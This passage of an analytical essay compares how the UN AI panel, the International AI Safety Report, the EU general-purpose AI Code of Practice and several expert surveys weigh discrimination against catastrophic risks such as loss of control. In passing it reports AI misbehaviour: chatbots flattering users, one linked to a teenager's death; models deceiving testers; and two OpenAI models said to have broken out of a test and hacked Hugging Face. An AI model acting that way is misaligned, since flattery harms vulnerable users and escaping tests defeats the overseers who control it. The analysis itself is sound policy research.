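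The United Nations panel's strongest material on unequal treatment is about language. Researchers found that machine translation into Tigrinya, which at least 7 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors could kill someone, and they affect people whom AI companies have little commercial reason to serve. The panel discusses discrimination more generally only in short passages. In one, it says that poorly designed AI can lead to discriminatory outcomes, and cites three papers from FAccT.

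### Whether one mechanism connects the risks

The UN panel groups bias, deception, flattery and loss of control as "alignment risks", which arise when AI behaves in ways that diverge from human goals and values. This treats discrimination as a failure of alignment, the central subject of safety research. However, the panel does little to explain how discrimination and loss of control are related. One of its key points is that alignment failures and security flaws "interact and compound", but the next sentence only repeats the list of four risks.

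Concentration of power is a better candidate for a common mechanism. According to the panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, and private companies produced 91% of the total. The panel argues that this concentration lets companies charge high prices and may shift income from workers to owners. It also contributes to AI that works badly in most languages, and it could help authoritarian governments watch and control people.

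The argument can extend to catastrophe. The same few companies decide which safeguards to use and when a model is safe to release, and they design most of the tests themselves. If they compete by skimping on safety, everyone bears the risk. The panel makes each of these points and warns of a "race to the bottom", but it never connects them. Its discussion of loss of control covers what AI agents can do and how poorly people can monitor them, not who owns them.

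The panel's own comparison of models would also complicate the argument. A company is most able to prevent misuse when it keeps a model private, even if the panel thinks it currently does too little, and has almost no ability to do so once anyone can download the model. Open models reduce the power of a few companies and let people adapt AI to languages such as Tigrinya, but they also make it easier for criminals to remove the safeguards. Concentrating control of AI in a few companies may therefore worsen inequality while reducing some catastrophic risks.

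Flattery is a more precise link between ethics and safety concerns, though the panel doesn't fully develop it. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training chatbots on those preferences makes them flatter users. The panel connects this to paranoia and suicide, including the death of a 14-year-old boy whose AI companion had urged him to "come home". It also calls flattery an alignment failure that hostile people could exploit. Training that rewards approval could lead models to tell safety testers, as well as lonely users, what they want to hear.

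The narrower 2026 Safety Report has the clearest common mechanism, which is economic. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies invest too little in preventing harm that falls on other people. Their example is fake intimate imagery, which hurts the people in the pictures and not the company that built the model. They add that delaying a release for more testing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The same reasoning applies equally to a stolen weapons recipe or an AI that escapes control, and it implies that the same rules on liability or testing could help with both kinds of harm. But it appears in a chapter on managing risks, separate from the chapter that describes them.

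The reports mostly set societal and catastrophic risks side by side without connecting them. Press coverage made this more obvious. UN News' *‘The science is here’* lists deaths linked to flattering chatbots and the lack of reliable control over AI agents as separate warnings. The reports may keep these risks apart partly because nobody can yet demonstrate the links between them. The UN panel accepts that scientists don't yet understand how effects on individuals turn into effects on society.

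### Division of labour or renewed separation

Bengio and colleagues present their narrower scope as a division of labour, in which one group updates the evidence on the most advanced AI each year and the UN panel covers everything else. It helps that Bengio leads both groups and that the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for its account of alignment. Trying to cover every topic in one report might also mean that none is covered well.

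However, the UN panel has not yet replaced the coverage that the Safety Report dropped. The panel had published nothing when Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, and five months later it released a preliminary report that covers a far wider range of subjects in about 40 pages. That report has only a few short passages on the environment, which took up eleven pages in the 2025 Safety Report, and little more than a mention of copyright. It also has no account of bias comparable to the Safety Report's earlier section, which explained where bias comes from, how to measure it and why attempts to fix it fail.

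The other reading is that the communities have separated again, with safety researchers keeping the Safety Report and ethics researchers getting the one about human rights. The UN panel is evidence against a complete separation, because it took on both sets of concerns, and Bengio and Ressa both spoke of extreme risks when they launched its report. Ressa, a journalist, named dangers "to societies, to security, and to our species". The Safety Report also kept jobs and manipulation and added autonomy. Like the British institute, it kept societal harms that concerned advanced AI's effects on its users or the economy, but dropped discrimination.

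The Safety Report now covers AI that deceives its testers but includes little about AI that works worse for some citizens than for others. In 2025 it covered the two in consecutive sections. In terms of remit, the divide narrowed only briefly here, because the Safety Report dropped bias as a topic in less than two years. The UN panel has only just started, and its proposed special briefs include the environment, child safety and the courts, but none is specifically about discrimination.

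## Which risks the European code for general-purpose AI makes companies assess

The Safety Report advises governments, and companies don't have to act on it. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives companies legal duties, and gives extra ones to those that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts spent nine months writing a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part in the discussions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Signing is voluntary, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny because they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

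The experts had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. Large-scale discrimination was on their list until March 2025.

### What the Act counts as a systemic risk

The extra duties concern "systemic risk", and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reprint the Act's definition. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
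- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale from the company that builds a model to the businesses that use it in their products.

Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

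The second condition names fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, but the first may exclude many threats to them. Suppose a bank uses a leading language model to assess loan applications, and the model turns down women more often than men who repay equally well. This harms a fundamental right and could affect millions of people if other banks use the same model. But simpler software can discriminate in the same way, so a company could argue that the risk isn't "specific" to the most advanced models.

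### The list in four versions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), published on 14 November, listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic, including "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The table shows what happened to each risk, using the drafters' headings.

| November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
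|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" | "Cyber offence" |
| "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" |
| "Loss of Control" | "Loss of human oversight" | "Loss of control" | "Loss of control" |
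| "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development" | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| "Persuasion and manipulation" | "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation" |
| "Large-scale discrimination" | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Not mandatory | Not mandatory |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that December, made the entry on discrimination more precise. It gave the examples of many organisations using models to make high-stakes decisions and of one model passing illegal patterns on to the many products built on it. It excluded deliberate misuse and lawful free expression. Signatories would also have had to define the level they would consider unacceptable for every systemic risk they identified, including illegal discrimination.

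The December draft had a second group of risks that signatories only had to consider, including surveillance, loss of privacy, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination into a similar group, now headed "other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to assess a risk in this group only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities.

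The final text, of 10 July 2025, kept the four mandatory risks. Every signatory must assess whether its model could:

- help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contribute to an accident;
- escape people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down;
- enable large, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

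Of the risks the Code makes companies assess, only manipulation is mainly a societal harm. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but by signing the Code it committed to assessing something similar. The Code's definition of manipulation mentions exploiting people because of "protected characteristics", such as age or race. It could therefore cover a model that targets elderly people with lies on a large scale, but not one that gives them worse loan decisions.

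### Whether discrimination is "specific" to advanced models

A week after the March draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published the most detailed criticism of the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters had added a second test to the law. A model already had to be powerful enough to fall under the rules, and the draft also required each risk to come from whatever made the model more powerful than others. CDT pointed out that under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A prejudice in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products, even if the prejudice is not new.

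The drafters defended the narrow reading when they published the final Code. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had written the rules for only 5 to 15 companies and worried that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to clarify that the duties applied only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

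CDT's best evidence against them is research on African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but could also show more prejudice against its speakers, so companies can't assume that bias will disappear as models improve. But the smaller models showed prejudice too, so the finding doesn't settle whether the risk is "specific" to the largest.

One could raise the same doubt about chemical weapons. The medicine-design system that generated potential chemical weapons in 2022 was not a general-purpose model. The drafters still made assessing this risk mandatory, so companies don't have to show that it is specific to their models. There is good reason to treat weapons more strictly, since an attack could kill many people before anyone could respond. But that reason concerns the severity of the harm, which was not the drafters' stated reason for removing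 discrimination from the mandatory risks.

CDT also argued that the March draft was out of step with other countries, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report covered privacy and the environment. That argument is weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped both. CDT also wrongly said that the March draft omitted environmental risk, which the draft listed among the risks for potential consideration.

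### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters accepted that the risks they removed were serious, but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT examined the laws the drafters named and found gaps in each.

| Law | What it does | The gap, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on AI systems | Regulates products such as loan-scoring software | The maker of a product often can't change the model inside it |
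| General Data Protection Regulation | Protects personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Makes the largest platforms assess risks to rights | Applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users |
| Digital Markets Act | Regulates dominant technology companies | Requires no assessment of risks to rights |

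The gap in the AI Act matters most for discrimination. A small firm that builds loan software on another company's model can't retrain that model, and it has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving its customers technical information. CDT added that the March draft did not require model companies to tell such firms what they had done to detect bias in their training data.

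The drafters' position has some merit. A lender can check a system's decisions against its own applicants, whereas the company that built the model may not know that anyone is using it for loans. One of the drafters' criteria for choosing risks, listed in December, was whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess them. But the British institute's career-advice experiment showed that discrimination can meet that criterion, because the institute didn't need to know which schools might use the model.

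A short list also saves work. Signatories have to run state-of-the-art tests for each systemic risk, usually with outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and the final Code suggests at least 20 working days for most of these tests. A company that had to do this for every right in EU law might do all of the tests badly.

However, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to download, had objected to the list of mandatory risks since the first draft. It repeated the objection in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns and not try to predict the state of the technology years ahead. Hacking and loss of control had become immediate concerns less than a year and a half later, in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's platform.

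Some critics wanted a longer list even before discrimination was removed from it. In its comments on the December version, CAIDP, a policy group, asked the drafters to add "violations of fundamental rights at scale".

### What signatories must do about other risks

The final Code partly met these objections. It dropped the heading "for potential consideration" and made fundamental rights one of five types of risk that signatories must use to identify systemic risks. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, signatories start by listing possible risks from those types. The examples they must draw on include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power.

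Suppose a company is about to release a model that might discriminate. It has to go through these steps:

1. It lists the risks that could come from the model and be systemic, using information such as reports of past incidents and evidence about similar models.
2. It analyses where each risk comes from and what kind of risk it is. "Discriminatory bias" is among the sources that the Code names.
3. It decides whether the risk is systemic. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, while growing with the model's reach counts only as a "contributing" characteristic.
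4. If the answer is yes, the company has to test for the risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. If the answer is no, it can stop there, but its report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, must describe how it identified risks.

A company that decides discrimination is a systemic risk therefore has to treat it almost as seriously as the risk of biological weapons. The main difference is that the company may judge discrimination by criteria other than measurable capability levels, which it can't do for the four mandatory risks. But the company makes the decision in step 3 itself, and deciding that the risk is systemic means more work and perhaps a delayed release. The AI Office can question a weak explanation, but only if it has the staff to read the reports closely.

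A company that answers no may still have to tell regulators later about discrimination it never tested for. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, and CDT notes that such incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page that chronicles the drafting, records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and that Meta had refused. Meta must still comply with the Act itself.

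The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

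Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, whereas the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. With so few staff, the office will probably look at the four mandatory risks first, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

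Lawmakers have also amended the Act, with mixed results for rights. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Omnibus law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people who have not consented. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It is stronger than a duty to assess the risk of such material, which the code's drafters had never made mandatory.

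The same law postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, such as loan-scoring software, until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The drafters had relied partly on these rules to deal with discrimination. National regulators will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact. A working regulator therefore already covers the mandatory risks, but some of the main protections against discrimination by AI won't apply for another year.

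Companies' own safety frameworks, which explain how they manage systemic risk, may not make up for the delay. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". A template doesn't show what companies do, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which left out persuasion, was similarly narrow. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to hold back a model that did badly in its tests for bias only if the company had first decided that discrimination was a systemic risk and then found the risk unacceptable.

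## What surveys of researchers and the public show

The British institute, the International AI Safety Report and the European code all now give cyber-attacks and weapons more attention than discrimination. Surveys can help show whether these priorities reflect expert opinion. They are less useful for showing whether the two communities' opinions have moved closer since 2023, because nobody has surveyed members of both and then surveyed the same people again a few years later.

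The broadest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. The panel included staff of the British and Korean safety institutes, risk managers from large companies, university researchers and government policymakers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On the panel, 100 people said they had expertise in discrimination, and 125 in AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's.

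For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

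| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or less | At least 11% | 11% |
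| Discrimination | 100 | 3.44 or less | More than 5% | 5–10% |

The trade news site PPC Land reports the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from criminals, a misaligned system or an accident. It tied for the highest severity score with weapons and cyber-attacks and with competition between developers. But false information, in fifth place, scored only 0.05 points lower, so the order of the top five means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more but are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

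These experts mixed safety and ethics concerns in their rankings. Power centralization, a long-standing concern on the ethics side, came just behind dangerous capabilities. The experts also gave environmental harm a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, although the Safety Report had dropped its section on the environment. Discrimination, however, was outside the top five for severity, and the experts thought precautions would bring its chance of catastrophe below 10%. On that risk, at least, the institutions' priorities are close to the panel's.

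Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyber-attacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance. Two large camps, each united behind one risk, would have produced much higher figures, but the percentages alone can't rule out a safety camp that split its choices between weapons, dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

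### Who rated each risk, and on what scale

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the 34 who rated environmental harm were mostly different people from the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities. Comparing the two scores therefore partly means comparing two groups of people. Specialists may also have chosen their field because they already thought the risk was serious. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all respondents chose their top concerns, but twentieth when those who knew about it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the severity scale leaves out something they care about.

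The scale fits some harms better than others. For discrimination, level 5 is "systemic oppression at global scale", and level 4 includes "apartheid-like conditions". "Clear to systemic discrimination" is level 2, called "minor", alongside injuries in which nobody dies. Loan software that consistently turned down women might score no higher unless the practice spread widely or cost people a lot of money. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. So a system that damages privacy, jobs and people's rights equally severely scores no higher than one that does the same damage to privacy alone.

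Average severity ratings can hide large differences in what experts expect. One expert rating discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm (level 3) and 30 on "severe" (level 4), because companies were rapidly adopting biased AI for hiring, credit and healthcare. The average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. If an expert on dangerous capabilities put 40 points on "negligible" (level 1) and 60 on "catastrophic" (level 5), the average would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4. The two averages are almost the same, although the first expert is certain of serious harm and the second is split between hardly any harm and disaster.

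Average severity understates catastrophe, because each step up the scale stands for roughly a hundred times more financial loss but adds only one point. The chance of catastrophe ignores harms short of catastrophe, so it would record the first expert's concern about discrimination as zero. This measure suits risks that may never happen better than harms that are already happening. The study uses it for the first finding in its list of highlights, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

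"Catastrophe" also has a looser meaning here than in most arguments about extinction. Another expert thought that, even with pragmatic precautions, society would struggle to keep the cost of biased decisions under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe, in five years without any single event that most people would call catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds aren't equivalent across kinds of harm, and say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

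The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably think about it more than most, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The panelists read each other's reasons for three months, which may have brought their answers closer together, as a Delphi study is meant to do. Researchers who avoid each other's conferences don't have the same chance to exchange reasons.

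### What averages hide

Even perfectly measured averages would not show whether the same people worry about both kinds of risk. If, on a scale of 1 to 5, fifty people rate bias 5 and loss of control 1, and another fifty do the reverse, both averages are 3. The averages would also be 3 if all hundred people rated both risks 3, but only the first group is split into two camps.

| How the hundred people answer | Average for each risk | Correlation between the two ratings | People who give both risks a 4 or 5 |
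|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty rate bias 5 and loss of control 1, and fifty do the reverse | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Everyone rates both 3 | 3 | Undefined, because nobody differs | 0 |
| Fifty rate both 5, and fifty rate both 1 | 3 | +1 | 50 |

The useful statistic is the correlation between each person's rating of bias and the same person's rating of loss of control. A positive correlation would mean that people who worry about one tend to worry about the other, while a strongly negative one would mean that they tend to dismiss it. Because some people rate every risk highly, the correlation should be at least as strong as those between other pairs of risks. It would also help to count the people who rate both risks highly, since a correlation doesn't show how worried anyone is. To show that the divide had narrowed, researchers would have to find that the correlation had risen over time.

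The Delphi's public data allow this calculation only if they keep each anonymous expert's ratings together. Saeri and colleagues say that all their data are public, but also that they reported experts' contributions "only in aggregate". As the example shows, aggregates aren't enough. Even a file with one row per expert would give the correlation only for people who claimed expertise in both subjects. There are probably a fair number of them, since the average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, but people who know both fields are the least likely to belong to a camp. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone answered it. However, it allowed only three choices, so someone worried about five risks had to leave two out.

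If the same people answer questions about two concerns and large majorities hold each one, some people must hold both, whether or not the answers are correlated. For example, if 70% of a sample were seriously concerned about bias and 70% about loss of control, at least 40% would be seriously concerned about both, because the two figures add up to 140%.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a study by Bao and colleagues that sorted 2,352 AI scientists into profiles according to the risks and benefits they saw. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Averaging the answers would have made many of these people look like moderates. The same method could be used to sort people by their concern about bias and about loss of control.

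### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, questioning 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Most of these researchers belong to neither the ethics nor the safety community, so their answers help test the idea that everyone in AI has taken a side.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, the concentration of power 3.9% and inequality 3.8%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and the researchers call this low share a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

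That conclusion is too strong. The same reasoning would make the 4.5% for bias a corrective to the ethics field. The question allowed only one main worry, so a low figure can leave out people who care about a risk but don't put it first. The totals also depend on how answers are grouped. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and including them would bring the total for safety's central concerns to as much as 7.4%, about the same as for jobs. Malicious use could belong to either camp. One person in that category was worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and explicitly not about a superintelligence that goes rogue.

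The researchers' answers varied somewhat between groups. Eight per cent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Among people who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks, was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%). This is weak evidence about individuals, because each person was supposed to name only one concern. Still, the privacy result does not fit the idea that believing in very powerful AI makes people forget about present harms.

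On other questions, ethics concerns had wide support. Almost all the researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and two-thirds thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects.

The answers are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey also came two years before two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Researchers might now be more worried about controlling AI.

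An older survey, by the research group AI Impacts, did much to bring extinction into the debate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, covers 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023. On one version of its question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was over three times as high because some people gave very large numbers, so this average, too, describes few of the respondents.

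O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters and offered them no other way to describe their concerns. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, was invited to take part but didn't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that such surveys attract more junior people and those keen to be heard. The same bias could affect O'Donovan's survey, which had a response rate of 7.6%.

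### Why experts disagree about existential risk

Field (2025) tried to explain the disagreement with a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas.

The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. This fits the argument by Bristow and colleagues that the fields divide over how likely AI is to slip out of control.

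| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks" | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups were much closer on whether researchers should consider catastrophic risks than on how big the risks are. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' attention. The overlap suggests that the two clusters describe tendencies rather than a strict division into believers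 and sceptics.

Field attributes much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with safety concepts. For example, 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea from the King Midas argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts better. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. Some well-informed critics also reject the King Midas argument.

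The figures for safety researchers are especially unreliable. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that the group had only seven people. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

None of the nine statements mentions bias, privacy or any other present harm, so the survey can't show whether people who see AI as a tool worry more about discrimination or just worry less about AI. The first would mean there are two camps with different concerns. The second would mean the main division is between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't, with the ethics and safety communities both among the worried.

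### What the public thinks

O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Given a list of possible harms, the surveyed researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Both ethics and safety researchers study some of these, but none is the central concern of either field. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, which neither field studies much.

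The researchers and the public disagreed more about benefits. Among the public, 36% said they didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers, and 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The gap between AI researchers and the public may therefore be wider than many gaps between researchers, though the researchers were sampled worldwide and the public only in Britain.

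The results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters that used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Seventy per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. A year after the American poll, about 3% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey named existential risk as their main worry. These surveys covered different people, but they also asked different questions. Voters who call extinction risk a priority can say the same about pandemics, nuclear war and biased courts, while researchers asked for their main worry have to choose one.

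Opinions about extinction can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, whose institute warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% afterwards. Most of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers tell us little about the public. They also weren't asked about present harms, so the survey can't show whether greater worry about extinction reduced their concern about those harms.

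Newer surveys cover a wider range of subjects. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, published in November 2026, compares the public's views with those of people who work in AI, mostly on language technologies. Its review of earlier work includes a survey of 122 Germans. Cybersecurity was their most critical concern when the researchers considered both how bad and how likely each outcome seemed to respondents, who thought threats to their careers were unlikely.

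### Whether reading about extinction lowers other concerns

The distraction argument, that concern about future catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms, is partly a claim about psychology. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the psychological part in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

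In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots like people, concludes that this weighs against a simple version of the distraction argument as applied to individuals. The experiment is the best evidence available on that point because Hoes and Gilardi controlled what people read. Ordinary polls can't show whether the news changed people's concerns or their concerns led them to the news.

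The experiments are limited because participants saw only a few headlines, not years of coverage. A person can also report the same concern as before but stop reading about biased software because articles on superintelligence are more exciting. In addition, the participants were members of the public, whereas the critics in 2023 were mainly worried about the effect on ministers, funders and journalists.

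The greater difficulty is that concern, unlike a budget, has no fixed total. Someone can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about discrimination, so both scores on a questionnaire can rise. But if a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI in a year and spends six on loss of control, it has at most four left for biased lending and everything else. Every member could honestly say they care about biased lending as much as before, and lenders would still get less scrutiny.

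The review acknowledges that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention or agenda-setting. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. Coverage of a problem can shrink even when concern about it does not. For example, the Safety Report's writers dropped the section on bias without saying that they had stopped worrying about it.

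Budgets aren't completely fixed either, and Häggström pointed out that interest in safety might increase the total. Something like that happened in Britain, where the government's institute for frontier AI paid for trials on emotional dependence, though ministers ruled out a focus on bias. So new money for safety can pay for research on societal harms, but the people in charge of the money decide which harms are studied.

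An experiment could address the question more directly by asking participants to divide a fixed sum between auditing hiring software and preventing loss of control, for example, before and after reading about extinction. Their choices would show trade-offs that ratings of concern can't. But the money would be imaginary, and participants wouldn't have to answer to voters or shareholders. To measure the effect on actual budgets, researchers would need records of what governments, foundations and companies spent on each kind of work before and after 2023, and some way to estimate what they would have spent if nobody had been talking about extinction.

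## What studies of the research literature show

The main statistical evidence that the divide persists comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller presented in 2026 to an association that wants to unite the two fields. They traced who wrote papers with whom at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within ethics or within safety.

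### How the network study sorted authors

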